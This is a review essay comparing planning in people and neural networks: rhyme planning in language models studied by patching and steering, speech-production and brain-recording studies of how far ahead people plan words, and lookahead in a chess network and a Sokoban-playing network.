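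In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break. Up to about layer 30, patching the last word changes the rhyme. After that, patching the line break does. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 move most of the information. Patching only what these heads moved from the last word produced the other rhyme in 57% of lines, while patching random sets of heads never did.

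The estimates are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts, but steering on ten rhymes gave similar results in the largest model of each family. More importantly, Ma and Rui counted only the final rhyme, so their results show forward planning at the line break in Gemma 3 27B but not whether the plan shaped the words in between.

Patching also can't show that the model needs the copy at the line break. Maar and colleagues tested this in the same model, Gemma 3 27B, by blocking attention to particular tokens. The model still rhymed well when they blocked either the last word or the line break, but not when they blocked both. Either position seems to be enough without the other, a little like the two halves of the motor cortex in the waiting mice, although one of the model's two copies is just the word it has read.

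### Small models and the next word

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) looked for the plan at the line break in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The main experiment gave the models three lines of a four-line poem and steered them at the line break before the fourth. In one set-up on Gemma 2 2B, the third line ended in "about" and the injected word was "around". "Around" appeared in 703 of 720 new lines, but always as the first word. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which kept the poem's own rhyme. The intervention strongly affected the next word but had no lasting effect on the end of the line.

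The way each study chose features could explain this. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by working backwards from "rabbit", so they were likely to find features involved in the plan. Jacopin selected features by the words they promote in the output, which favours features that make a model write a word immediately.

Jacopin therefore also patched the whole state at the line break, a method that does not require finding the right features. Two poems were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. The activity at the line break reflected this difference. But copying that activity from one poem into the other at every layer produced the first poem's rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect in about 1.4% of lines.

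This is a convincing negative result for the line break in one small model. It doesn't show that the model improvises, because Jacopin left the last word of the third line unchanged. A model would behave the same way whether it attended back to that word from the beginning of the line or only at the end.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Position changed | Does the ending follow? | Do earlier words prepare for it? |
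|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Yes, 70% with an injected word | Yes, in examples |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1–32 billion parameters | Last word or line break | At the last word in all; at the line break mainly in two | More than chance in all |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6–14 billion | End of first line | About 40% in the larger models | Little over a whole line |
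| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6–70 billion | Last word or line break | At the last word in most; at the line break in one | Not measured |
| Jacopin | Four open models, 0.6–2.6 billion | Line break | No | No, only the next word changes |

Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different positions in the text. Maar and colleagues' claim that planning exists in models with only a billion parameters is based on changes at the last word of the first line, while Jacopin's negative result concerns the line break, so both can be right. At the line break, Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme effectively only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui found this only in Gemma 3 27B, which is consistent because they did not test Gemma 2.

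Changing the last word is also weaker evidence of a plan. If researchers push the activity at "wing" towards words like "light", the model behaves much as if the first line had ended with "light". Even a model that looked back for a rhyme only at the last moment would then choose a different last word. To show planning, researchers also need evidence that the earlier words adapt, which is why the tests with the last word removed matter so much.

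Those tests set different standards. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and counted any return of the rhyme above chance as a positive result. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and steered the model towards the new rhyme while it finished the couplet. Such strong steering may make a model produce the rhyme after almost any words, which could hide a small benefit from the words before it. In Maar and colleagues' test, a result above chance may reflect only the last few words. A short plan that starts late in the line would fit both sets of results.

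Researchers also differ in what they count as the planned item. It was a rhyme sound in most of the open-model experiments but a particular word in the Claude examples. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two Gemma models at the line break towards either "night" or "light", which share a rhyme. They could change the probability of the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, less than when they steered between different rhymes. The swap of "fight" for "light" in Sonnet 4.5 was also between words that share a rhyme, which is the more difficult kind of change.

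Model size only partly explains the differences between models. Within the Qwen-3 family, larger models were better at choosing "an", and in Gemma 3 only the largest model used the line break. But Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in any of the open-model studies, did not use the line break, while Gemma 2 9B did. The way models divide text into tokens doesn't fully explain the differences either. Gemma 3 gives the comma and the line break separate tokens, whereas Qwen and Llama combine them, but the smaller Gemma 3 models also have separate tokens and did not use the line break.

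### Larger models

The evidence from larger models is thinner. Causal tests gave a negative result at the line break in Llama 3.1 70B and, with the swap in Sonnet 4.5, a positive result on one couplet. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* examines Claude Opus 4.6 with a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet, the descriptions mentioned "rabbit" as the planned ending before the model reached it.

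That reading is decoding evidence, like the probe results at the line break. Training rewards descriptions that help to reconstruct the state, whether or not the model goes on to use what they describe. The word could be present in Opus 4.6 without having much effect on the line that follows. In Llama 3.1 70B, the rhyme was readable at the line break, but changing the activity there made almost no difference to the next line.

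## How far ahead do people plan what they say, and do models match it?

A person making up a couplet aloud, like a model writing one, has to end on a rhyme and choose earlier words that lead to it. The person also has to move their lips and tongue, and listeners may not wait while they think. Most research on speech production is about ordinary words and sentences rather than verse. Much of it concerns planning scope, which is how much of an utterance a speaker prepares before starting. This scope differs for meaning, words and sounds.

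### A crushing blow

Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer (1999), in *A theory of lexical access in speech production*, divide the preparation of a word into stages that run in one direction. For someone who says "It was a crushing blow", they are roughly as follows:

1. Conceptual preparation: the speaker decides to describe an event as a severe setback.
2. Lexical selection: the speaker chooses "crushing" and "blow" over alternatives such as "heavy" and "setback".
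3. Morphological and phonological encoding: the speaker retrieves the parts of each word ("crush" and "-ing"), then their sounds, and arranges the sounds into syllables.
4. Phonetic encoding: the syllables become instructions for the lips, tongue and larynx.
5. Articulation: the speaker says the words.

In fluent conversation people get through two or three words a second.

Slips of the tongue suggest how these stages overlap. A person who says "blushing crow" instead of "crushing blow" has chosen the right words in the right order but swapped their opening consonants, so the mistake probably arose at the third stage. The speaker must also have had the sounds of "blow" available before starting to say "crushing", or "bl" could not have come out first.

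Speakers seem to choose words further ahead than they prepare their sounds. *How Incremental Is Language Production?* (Ferreira and Swets, 2002) describes a 1996 experiment in which Antje Meyer had people produce simple Dutch sentences while they heard a distracting word. They started later when the distracting word was related in meaning to either noun in the sentence, but a word related in sound made a difference only for the first noun. They had apparently selected both nouns before speaking but had prepared the sounds of only the first.

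### A sum at the end of a sentence

People sometimes start to speak with almost nothing ready. In 1998, Marc Brysbaert and colleagues asked French and Dutch speakers to add numbers such as 21 and 4 aloud. French puts the tens first in "twenty-five", while Dutch has "five and twenty". French speakers began 56 ms sooner when the 21 came first, and Dutch speakers began 51 ms sooner when the 4 came first. Each group apparently started once it had the first part of the answer. The difference between the languages disappeared when people typed their answers in digits.

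Ferreira and Swets tested whether people plan a whole sentence before they start saying it. They asked 96 people to add two two-digit numbers. One group said only the answer, another said "47 is the answer", and a third said "The answer is 47". On problems that needed no carrying, all three groups took about 2.3 seconds to start speaking, and harder sums delayed them all equally. If people planned only the next word or two, the third group should have started almost immediately and worked out the sum while speaking.

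In a second experiment, 50 people had to start saying "The answer is" before a shrinking bar on the screen ran out. They now started after 634 ms on the same kind of problem and still got 96% of the answers right. They did some of the arithmetic while talking, since they took longer to say "the answer is" when the sum was harder. Even so, a harder ones column, which determines the last digit, delayed the start by 26 ms, so they had begun to work on the end of the sentence before they started speaking.

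Ferreira and Swets conclude that the extent to which people plan as they speak is "under strategic control". But their two experiments differed in more than time pressure. In the first, the arithmetic problem vanished as soon as a person spoke, which was a good reason to finish the sum first. In the second, it stayed on the screen. The delays also reflect the time people needed to work out what to say, not just to find words for it.

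Maar and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people plan ahead, then ask whether language models do too. They looked for both forward and backward planning in models. Preparing the sum early resembles forward planning, but the experiment could not show backward planning, because the words "the answer is" are the same whatever the sum. The choice between "a" and "an" would be a better test of backward planning in people, as it was in models.

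Planning scope also varies when no arithmetic is involved. Wheeldon and Lahiri (1997), in *Prosodic Units in Speech Production*, measured it in phonological words, units of speech in which a short word such as "the" usually joins its neighbour. When people had time to prepare a sentence, the delay before they started speaking depended on the number of phonological words in the whole sentence, even when the number of ordinary words and syllables was the same. When they had to answer a question as quickly as possible, only the complexity of the first phonological word mattered. In a later review, Brown-Schmidt and Konopka (2015) note that people describing several objects sometimes plan one of them before speaking and sometimes two. They also note that such experiments usually can't distinguish how much of the message a speaker has prepared from how much of the sentence.

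### Neurons that carry the sounds of the next word

Brain recordings can show what people have prepared to say, while delays show only that they have prepared something. In *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans*, Khanna, Muñoz and colleagues (2024) recorded 272 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of five people who were awake during surgery to implant a deep brain stimulator. The patients said 4,263 words in a task that did not let them simply repeat what they had heard.

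During the half-second before a word, activity in 127 of the neurons reflected the sounds in it. Some neurons changed their firing before words with sounds made at the lips, such as "p" and "b". A quarter of all the neurons responded to particular syllables, and responded less when the same sounds came in a different order. A decoder could also predict the sounds of words left out of its training, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5.

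Information about prefixes and suffixes peaked about 405 ms before the word, information about sounds at 195 ms, and information about syllables at 70 ms. Levelt and colleagues propose this same order within the third stage. Khanna and colleagues call the support tentative, and they did not test how people retrieve meanings or arrange words into sentences.

In *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words*, Abramovich Krasa, Kunz and colleagues (2026) looked for the limits of such a plan. Their two participants had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which had left their speech largely unintelligible. Both had electrodes in and near the premotor cortex, an area that prepares movements. They heard a nonsense word such as "kah-nah-sh", waited for a signal and then tried to say it. The researchers used every combination of a few consonants so that knowing one consonant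 wouldn't help predict the next.

During the wait, decoders could identify all three consonants from activity in two of the areas. The activity for a whole word was approximately a sum of contributions from its consonants:

$$y = p_1\beta_1 + p_2\beta_2 + p_3\beta_3$$

Here $y$ is the predicted activity, $p_i$ is the consonant in position $i$, and $\beta_i$ gives the activity that each consonant contributes there. With four consonants and three positions, the brain would need 12 patterns instead of 64, one for each possible word. Reusing these patterns may help people prepare words they have never said. In one area, the sum explained 57% of the variance in activity averaged over trials, but only 13% on single trials.

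The plan mostly stopped at the end of the first word. When one participant prepared to say "clouds", "vanish" and "abruptly" in various orders, a decoder scored 0.75 on the first word, 0.55 on the second and 0.48 on the third, where 0.5 is chance. Word length does not explain this, because the last two consonants of a four-syllable sequence were easier to decode when the researchers presented the sequence as one nonsense word than when they presented it as two.

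The activity was probably not just a memory of what the participant had heard, because the participant had heard all three real words and a simple memory of them should have contained more than the first. Some evidence does fit the memory explanation, since decoders trained while participants listened also worked while they prepared and spoke. A more serious concern is that people with ALS may pause for longer between words than other speakers and so have less need to prepare the second. Abramovich Krasa and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that other regions may prepare several words at once.

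### Several words at once

Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches*, studied the same two people as they tried to say about 20,000 whole sentences. Decoders could detect information about several successive words at the same moment from a single patch of cortex 3.2 mm across. Information about a word was present well before the person tried to say it. This seems to contradict a one-word limit on planning.

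Participants had just read each sentence on a screen, and information about the words had an early peak at about that time, which may reflect reading rather than planning. Neighbouring words in real sentences also predict one another, so a decoder might do well on the next word by recognising the current one. The test with "clouds", "vanish" and "abruptly" avoided this problem by using every combination. The evidence for a one-word limit is therefore stronger for the detailed preparation of sounds, and the whole-sentence results suggest that coarser information about later words may also be present.

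Not every brain area that is active during speech holds a plan. Stavisky, Willett and colleagues (2019), in *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech*, recorded from the hand area of motor cortex in two people with paralysis who could still talk. A decoder identified the word from activity during speech in 84% of trials for one person and 62% for the other. It did little better than chance when it used activity from the half-second after they heard the word they would have to say.

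### From context to keystrokes

Speaking moves muscles in the face, which disturbs MEG. In *From Thought to Action*, Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025) avoided this by studying typing. They recorded brain activity in 35 skilled Spanish typists using MEG or scalp electrodes. Each typist read a sentence of five to eight words, remembered it for a second and a half, then typed it without seeing the letters appear.

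Zhang and colleagues trained decoders to read four kinds of information from typists' brain activity: a word's context, the word itself, its syllables and its letters. In the second before a typist began a word, these became readable in roughly that order. The decoders could read words up to 1.5 seconds before the first keystroke, and as many as five successive letters from a single moment of activity.

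The order fits a plan that works down from meaning to movement, but some of the evidence for the top level is ambiguous. The researchers represented context with activity from GPT-2, an early language model, given the sentence up to and including the current word. Since the person has usually typed most of that text already, early information about context could be a record of the sentence so far rather than a plan for the rest. The participants were also typing a sentence from memory, so they didn't have to choose their words.

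It is also unclear how strictly the stages of language production follow one another. Some evidence suggests that meaning, sound and articulation become active together soon after a person sees a picture. Carota, Schoffelen and colleagues addressed this evidence in *The time course of language production* (2022), using MEG to study 34 people. According to Zhang and colleagues, the results suggested a progression from meaning to sound instead.

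If the brain represents five letters at once, it has to keep them in order. Zhang and colleagues found that the neural pattern for each letter kept changing. Decoders could identify a letter for about 1.1 seconds, but a decoder trained at the moment of the keystroke worked for only 280 ms. At any moment, successive letters were therefore at different points in the same sequence of patterns and did not interfere with each other. Gadonneix and colleagues found a similar arrangement for sounds, syllables and words.

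Both groups compare this with the way a transformer marks each token's position to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The comparison works for keeping items in order, but not for planning. A transformer gives positions to tokens that are already in the text, whereas the typists' brains also represented letters they had yet to type. A rhyme that a model has planned has no token or position of its own until the model writes it.

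### Starting from the sound

None of the participants in these experiments had to find a rhyme, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether people plan rhymes as Claude seems to.

*Rightward incrementality in encoding simple phrasal forms in speech production* reports seven experiments in which people produced one of three short Dutch phrases as quickly as possible. They were faster when all three phrases began with the same element, but not when only the endings matched. Knowing *op* in advance helps with *opzoeken* ("to look up"), and knowing *zoek* helps with *zoek op* ("look up!"). Speakers therefore seem to build the form of a phrase from its beginning. A rhyme, which gives a poet only the end of a line, may help in finding a word, but if these results extend to verse, it would not help much in preparing to say the line.

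Rhyming also reverses part of the usual order. In the theory of Levelt and colleagues, a speaker goes from a meaning to a word and from the word to its sound. In the carrot couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku went from a rhyme sound to candidate words. A human poet must also search for words by their sound, so this reversal doesn't distinguish the model from a poet. It means that the research on ordinary speech describes a different task from rhyming.

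### Is "rabbit" a word, a sound or a constraint?

The planned "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku most resembles a candidate word in lexical selection. It shaped the words before it, as a chosen word would, but the model had not clearly selected it over "habit". In most of the open-model experiments, the planned item was a rhyme sound, a looser constraint such as "end with something that rhymes with 'night'".

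A rhyme constraint fixes only a word's last few sounds and leaves the word open, whereas a sound form, as Levelt and colleagues use the term, belongs to a word the speaker has already chosen and includes all its sounds in order. Language models have little use for full sound forms because they write many common words as single tokens, with no step at which "cr" and "bl" could change places.

Homophones would help to test whether a model plans a specific word or only its sound. Researchers could steer a model from "night" to "knight" at the line break, then examine the line it writes with the last word removed. If the remaining words now suited a man in armour, the model must have planned more than a sound. If they stayed the same, and the steering had clearly taken effect, the model probably planned only the rhyme.

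### Short plans, for different reasons

People and models often seem to prepare little of their exact wording in advance. A phrase like "an accountant" is usually a single phonological word in speech, so the shortest plans found in models would fit within the premotor limit. Ma and Rui found no sign of plans reaching eight tokens ahead in ordinary text. Both people and models can plan further ahead when a task gives them a reason to. People worked out a sum before saying "The answer is", and some models represented a rhyme at the line break.

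But the distances are hard to compare. At two or three words a second, a speaker would take about three seconds to cover the roughly eight tokens between the line break and the rhyme. That is much further ahead than people plan the sounds of a word, but not clearly further ahead than they choose which word to say.

Boundaries also seem to work differently in people and models. The premotor plan largely stopped at the end of a word, whereas Gemma 3 27B stored a rhyme at the line break for use at the end of the next line. Researchers could look for a similar limit in models by keeping a target word the same number of tokens away and varying whether a sentence ends in between. If steering towards the target worked much less well across the sentence boundary, models would have something more like the segments found in people.

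### No mouth and no clock

One good reason for speakers to have several sounds ready is that the tongue has to get into position for one sound while the mouth is still making another. A text model has nothing more to do to produce a token once it has selected it. The premotor plan therefore has no clear counterpart in the model, and its one-word limit is not a fair standard for how far a model should plan.

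A subtler difference is that an ordinary model makes one pass per token however hard the question is. It therefore can't wait two seconds before "The answer is", as people did in the first experiment by Ferreira and Swets, or draw the words out, as they did in the second. The closest it can come to a pause is to write extra text before the answer. In a pilot for the second experiment, four people were free to word their sentences as they liked and could have added extra words in the same way, but in all 448 trials they said "The answer is" and the sum.

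Researchers could give models the same sums with the same opening words. By patching activity at each token, they could test whether the model has worked out the digits before "The" or only by "is", and whether harder sums move that point later. This would measure how far ahead the model plans without using reaction times. If the result resembled that of the second experiment, the model would be using partial information about the last digit at the start and working out the rest along the way.

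A model's plan looks most like a speaker's in word choice, but the human evidence needed for that comparison is missing. In all the recordings of premotor cortex and of typing, the researchers supplied the words, and Khanna and colleagues did not test how people select them. None of the researchers changed the activity they recorded to see whether a different word would follow. Researchers could make a closer comparison by recording people as they finish couplets of their own and checking whether the brain represents the last word, or only its rhyme, before they begin the line.

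## Does lookahead in neural networks resemble the way people plan actions?

Planning an action usually means simulating several possible actions, evaluating where each would lead, and choosing among them on that basis. This is more demanding than preparing a word in advance, which a speaker can do without comparing it with any other. Games and puzzles are better than verse for testing whether neural networks plan this way, because some moves are plainly better than others and researchers can work out which.

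*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and a search as a process that generates several whole or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. A network could therefore follow a plan without having searched for one.

### Two moves to lunch

Suppose a person leaves the office for lunch. A left turn leads to a café, worth 4 to this person, and a sandwich bar, worth 1. A right turn leads to a noodle shop, worth 3, and a bakery, worth 2. Someone who plans imagines each first move $a$ followed by each second move $b$, and gives the first move the value of the best place it leads to:

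$$Q(a) = \max_b\, r(a,b)$$

Here $r(a,b)$ is the value of the place that moves $a$ and $b$ lead to. Turning left has a value of 4 and turning right has a value of 3, so the person turns left.

There are cheaper ways to reach the same decision. A person could simply remember from past lunches that left is worth 4 and right is worth 3. These are cached values, and using them requires no thought about cafés at all. A person could also remember where each turn usually leads, and combine that with what each place is worth now. This is the successor representation:

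$$V(a) = \sum_s M(a,s)\,r(s)$$

where $M(a,s)$ is how often turn $a$ has led to place $s$. This person has always gone to the café after turning left and to the noodle shop after turning right, so those two entries are 1 and the others are 0.

On an ordinary day, all three methods say left. They come apart when something changes and the person hears about it before setting out.

| | Planning | Cached values | Successor representation |
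|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Left (4 against 3) | Left (4 against 3) | Left (4 against 3) |
| The café is closed | Right (1 against 3) | Left (4 against 3) | Right (0 against 3) |
| The café is closed and the sandwich bar is now worth 5 | Left (5 against 3) | Left (4 against 3) | Right (0 against 3) |

In the last row, the cached values give the right answer by luck. The successor representation fails because its record of past lunches contains no visits to the sandwich bar. A good choice is therefore weak evidence of planning, in a person or a network, unless researchers can change the options or examine how the choice was made.

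### How far ahead people search

Chess is so complex that researchers have struggled to predict what individual players will do. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues used a simpler game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of 4 by 9 squares. They fitted a computer model of search to each person's moves. The model works like this:

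1. It gives each position a quick score, based on simple patterns of pieces.
2. It takes the most promising move and adds the opponent's possible replies.
3. It assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the player, and passes that score back to the move.
4. It compares the new score with those of the other moves, and extends whichever line now looks best.

In one illustration, two moves score 2.3 and 1.8, so the model examines the first. The opponent has three possible replies, which would leave the player with a score of 0.3, 4.8 or 5.2. The model expects the opponent to choose the reply that is worst for the player, so the first move's score falls to 0.3 and the second move looks better. The model also drops lines of play that score badly at the start, and it sometimes overlooks a pattern, as people do.

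The model predicted about 41% of the moves that 40 people made in games not used to fit it, well above chance. It predicted less closely how long they thought and, in a separate group of ten, which squares people looked at. Versions without the search predicted people's choices less well. When 30 people practised over five sessions, their estimated planning depth rose by about one move and their playing strength rose by 90 Elo points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention.

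Their estimates of search depth, four to six moves counting both players' moves, are probably too high. The model often keeps searching after its choice has settled, and adding a rule for stopping early lowered the estimates. The later moves in its search are also vaguer than the first few. Depth still increased with practice under these changes, so that finding is more secure than the depth estimates themselves. With 20 seconds per move instead of five, people searched about 0.6 moves deeper but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

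Depth also depends on the task. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* contrasts this kind of expert search with the shallower simulation people use to judge a game they have not played. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people collected gems on a grid, and the researchers counted depth in gems, each of which could take several steps to reach. A "depth of five" can therefore mean different amounts of planning.

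### Replay before a choice and after it

The most direct evidence for the simulation itself is replay, in which brain cells rapidly reactivate a sequence of places or states. *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay* notes that this evidence is clearest in rodents. Place cells in the rodent hippocampus each fire in a particular location, so researchers can read a route from the order in which the cells fire. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* describes how these sequences tend to trace the routes ahead when animals pause at a junction.

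In a 2013 experiment, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster had rats search for food in an arena two metres square. According to *Recurrent Spiking Networks Solve Planning Tasks*, the food appeared alternately at a known home location and at one of 36 possible places, while the researchers recorded about 250 hippocampal neurons at once. Before a rat set off for home, the path these neurons replayed closely matched the one it then took. The match was much weaker before the rat searched at random.

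*The content of hippocampal "replay"* reports that the replayed path occasionally led somewhere other than home, and that the rat was still very likely to follow it, even when that took it further from the food. An animal that reliably evaluated its simulations would have rejected those paths. Replay looks like planning, and it is good evidence that the rats simulated paths, but it is rather poor evidence that they evaluated them.

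Human studies use MEG, which cannot identify single cells. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more strongly when planning would be more useful. Replay can also occur without planning. After people learned the result, they instead replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past, which the researchers interpret as a way to preserve memories.

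Replay may make planning unnecessary. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* describes a 2021 experiment by Yunzhe Liu and colleagues in which people learned six sequences, each leading from one of three starting items to one of two endings. They then found out that one of the two sequences from a particular start led to a reward. After a rest, they also preferred the sequences from the other starts to the same ending, although they had not recently received a reward on those sequences. The researchers proposed that replay had passed the value of the ending back to the other starts.

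In the lunch example, this is like hearing that the café has closed and, that evening, going through every route to it and lowering the remembered value of each. The next day's choice would then need only cached values. *A unifying account of replay* reproduced the preference with a model that reactivates memories by their shared context and stores rewarded items more strongly, so even updating values may not be the purpose of the replay. *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* raises doubts about how well MEG can detect replay during rest.

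### What the prefrontal cortex might add

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) propose in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* that the prefrontal cortex determines when to simulate possible routes supplied by the hippocampus and how to use the results. Their artificial network can either act or spend time on a rollout, an imagined sequence of actions it would be likely to take. In a navigation task, it learned to use rollouts when the benefit was worth the delay. In the University of Cambridge's *What's going on in our brains when we plan?*, Mattar describes the prefrontal cortex as a simulator that tests actions on a map stored in the hippocampus.

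In a second account, all the steps of a plan are represented at once rather than imagined one after another. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, start from recordings in which different groups of neurons represented different future moments. They combine this arrangement with attractor dynamics, in which a network's activity settles into a stable pattern. The steps could then adjust to one another until they formed a workable sequence. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* adds that each step may stay in its own group of neurons during planning, then move from group to group during action so that the same group always represents the current step.

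These computer models show how a circuit could plan. In a 2022 review, Marcelo Mattar and Máté Lengyel concluded that brain activity is consistent with planning that is focused, limited in depth and serial, but that existing data cannot settle the details of the algorithm. The attractor account would explain focus and limited depth more easily than serial processing.

### A knight sacrifice in a chess network

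Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, is designed to plan by running a neural network on many possible future positions and using the results to choose a move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without this search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a token. It receives only the current position and gives a probability for every legal move in a single pass.

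In one puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to the square g6. Black's pawn has to take it, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook isn't there yet. Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching, replacing the network's activity at one square at a time with its activity from a slightly altered position, such as one with a piece removed.

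Across 22,500 puzzles, patching the square of the player's second move, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large effect. At layer 10, it lowered the odds of the correct move enough to cut a 50% probability to 13%. On a logarithmic scale, the most influential square with no obvious role had less than a third of that effect. One attention head often moved information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first, for example from h4 to g6. A probe predicted the player's second move in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% in an untrained network.

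Another experiment comes closer to testing evaluation. Some attention heads follow the way a particular piece, such as a rook, moves. The researchers stopped these heads from carrying information about what the piece could do after the later move. In the example, this should block the information that a rook on h4 gives checkmate. In 60% of the puzzles tested, the odds of the right first move fell by a factor of at least 4.5. The network therefore seems to use the consequences of a future move as well as the move itself. But the researchers chose puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

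Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used 609 puzzles with two good first moves that the network considered about equally likely. Disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. We would expect this if the later moves contributed to a score for each option, but it isn't decisive. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so anything that weakens one of two leading moves will strengthen the other. Cruz also found signs of lookahead as far as the seventh move, where they were faint, but could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

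The number of layers may not limit how far Leela looks ahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer with $k$ layers that can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead when searching a graph, and proves that training on suitable examples can produce it. Six layers give nine steps and seven give 17. Chess is a much harder problem, but Leela's 15 layers could in principle support more lookahead than it appears to use.

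### When the right move loses

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that looking ahead does not always lead a network to choose well. They adapted the logit lens to see which move Leela's network would play if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first at a middle layer, but the network ended up playing a different one. Most of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move.

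Patching and probes showed that the network still looked ahead in the puzzles it failed, with much the same pattern as in those it solved but somewhat weaker effects. However, its late layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers steered the network at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it found the right move in 71.7% of the failed puzzles. On a more general set, the same steering made the network solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved, so its caution sometimes helps.

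The network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. Sandmann and colleagues gave it the position after the right move and the position after the move the network had chosen. In 97.0% of cases, it rated the position after the right move higher. The network could therefore evaluate the outcomes correctly when given them as inputs, but its choice of move from the original position did not follow that evaluation. A search would have caught the mistake, and the full engine did find many of these moves when given enough time.

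People may miss sacrifices too, but the model of van Opheusden and colleagues suggests they do so for a different reason. The model discards a line that looks bad at first, before computing where it leads. Leela's network had already computed where the sacrifice led, then overrode that result. If people miss sacrifices because they discard the line early, telling them to examine the sacrifice should usually be enough to correct the mistake.

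### Plans that grow from both ends

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes through a small maze onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Two groups studied a network that learned the game from rewards, without any built-in simulator. The network's three layers run three times before each action, and it keeps its activity from one action to the next, so unlike Leela's network, it can continue working on a plan.

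Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning: the network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and use them to choose its actions. For each square of the maze, they trained probes to predict the direction in which the network would next push a box off that square. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and improved when they made the network wait before moving.

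Bush and colleagues tested whether these routes guided behaviour by building levels with a short route and a long one, then altering the network's activity to represent the long route. The network walked the long way in 90–99% of trials, depending on the layer, and pushed a box the long way in 56–81%. Random changes of a similar size made it go the long way in at most 34%.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less direct. In several examples, it first formed a route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one, or sent a box to a different target. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that it had evaluated the first plan, but it might instead have been unable to complete the route. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how the network extends a route from square to square, using connections that encode how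 each action changes a position. Obstacles add negative values, which would stop a route from growing through a wall. This is a form of simulation, because the connections contain part of a model of how the game works, but stopping a route from growing is different from rejecting a finished route in favor of a better one.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that the network compares plans in harder levels. Their probes could predict more than 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead, and changing the plan often changed where the boxes went. But they found no sign that the network holds two plans at once or assigns a value to each. They conclude, with low confidence, that it refines a single plan without explicit search. It may still compare plans in a form their probes could not read.

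One habit of this network does resemble human planning. It sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although every step carried a small penalty. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable times. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the network usually went on to take the same path. It had learned to take extra time to plan, much as the prefrontal model of Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar learned when to use rollouts. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* makes a similar case about people, who also have to decide when more thought is worth the time.

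### Simulation, evaluation and choice

| | Simulation | Evaluation | Choice among options |
|---|---|---|---|
| People playing four-in-a-row | Inferred from moves, timing and gaze | Inferred from moves | Inferred from moves |
| Rats heading for home | Recorded as replay | Doubtful | Unclear |
| Leela's network without outer search | Future moves affect the first move | Partial: some consequences count | Between first moves, but safe play can override lookahead |
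| Sokoban network | Routes grow step by step | Suggested by revised plans | No comparison of complete plans found |

Van Opheusden and colleagues had to include evaluation and choice in their model to explain how people played, but they did not record brain activity. In neural networks, by contrast, researchers can see and alter the representations of future moves, but have had the most trouble finding the evaluation. No experiment has yet shown future moves, evaluation and choice together in the activity of a human brain during a single decision. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest looking in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, for neurons whose activity follows the value of future positions.

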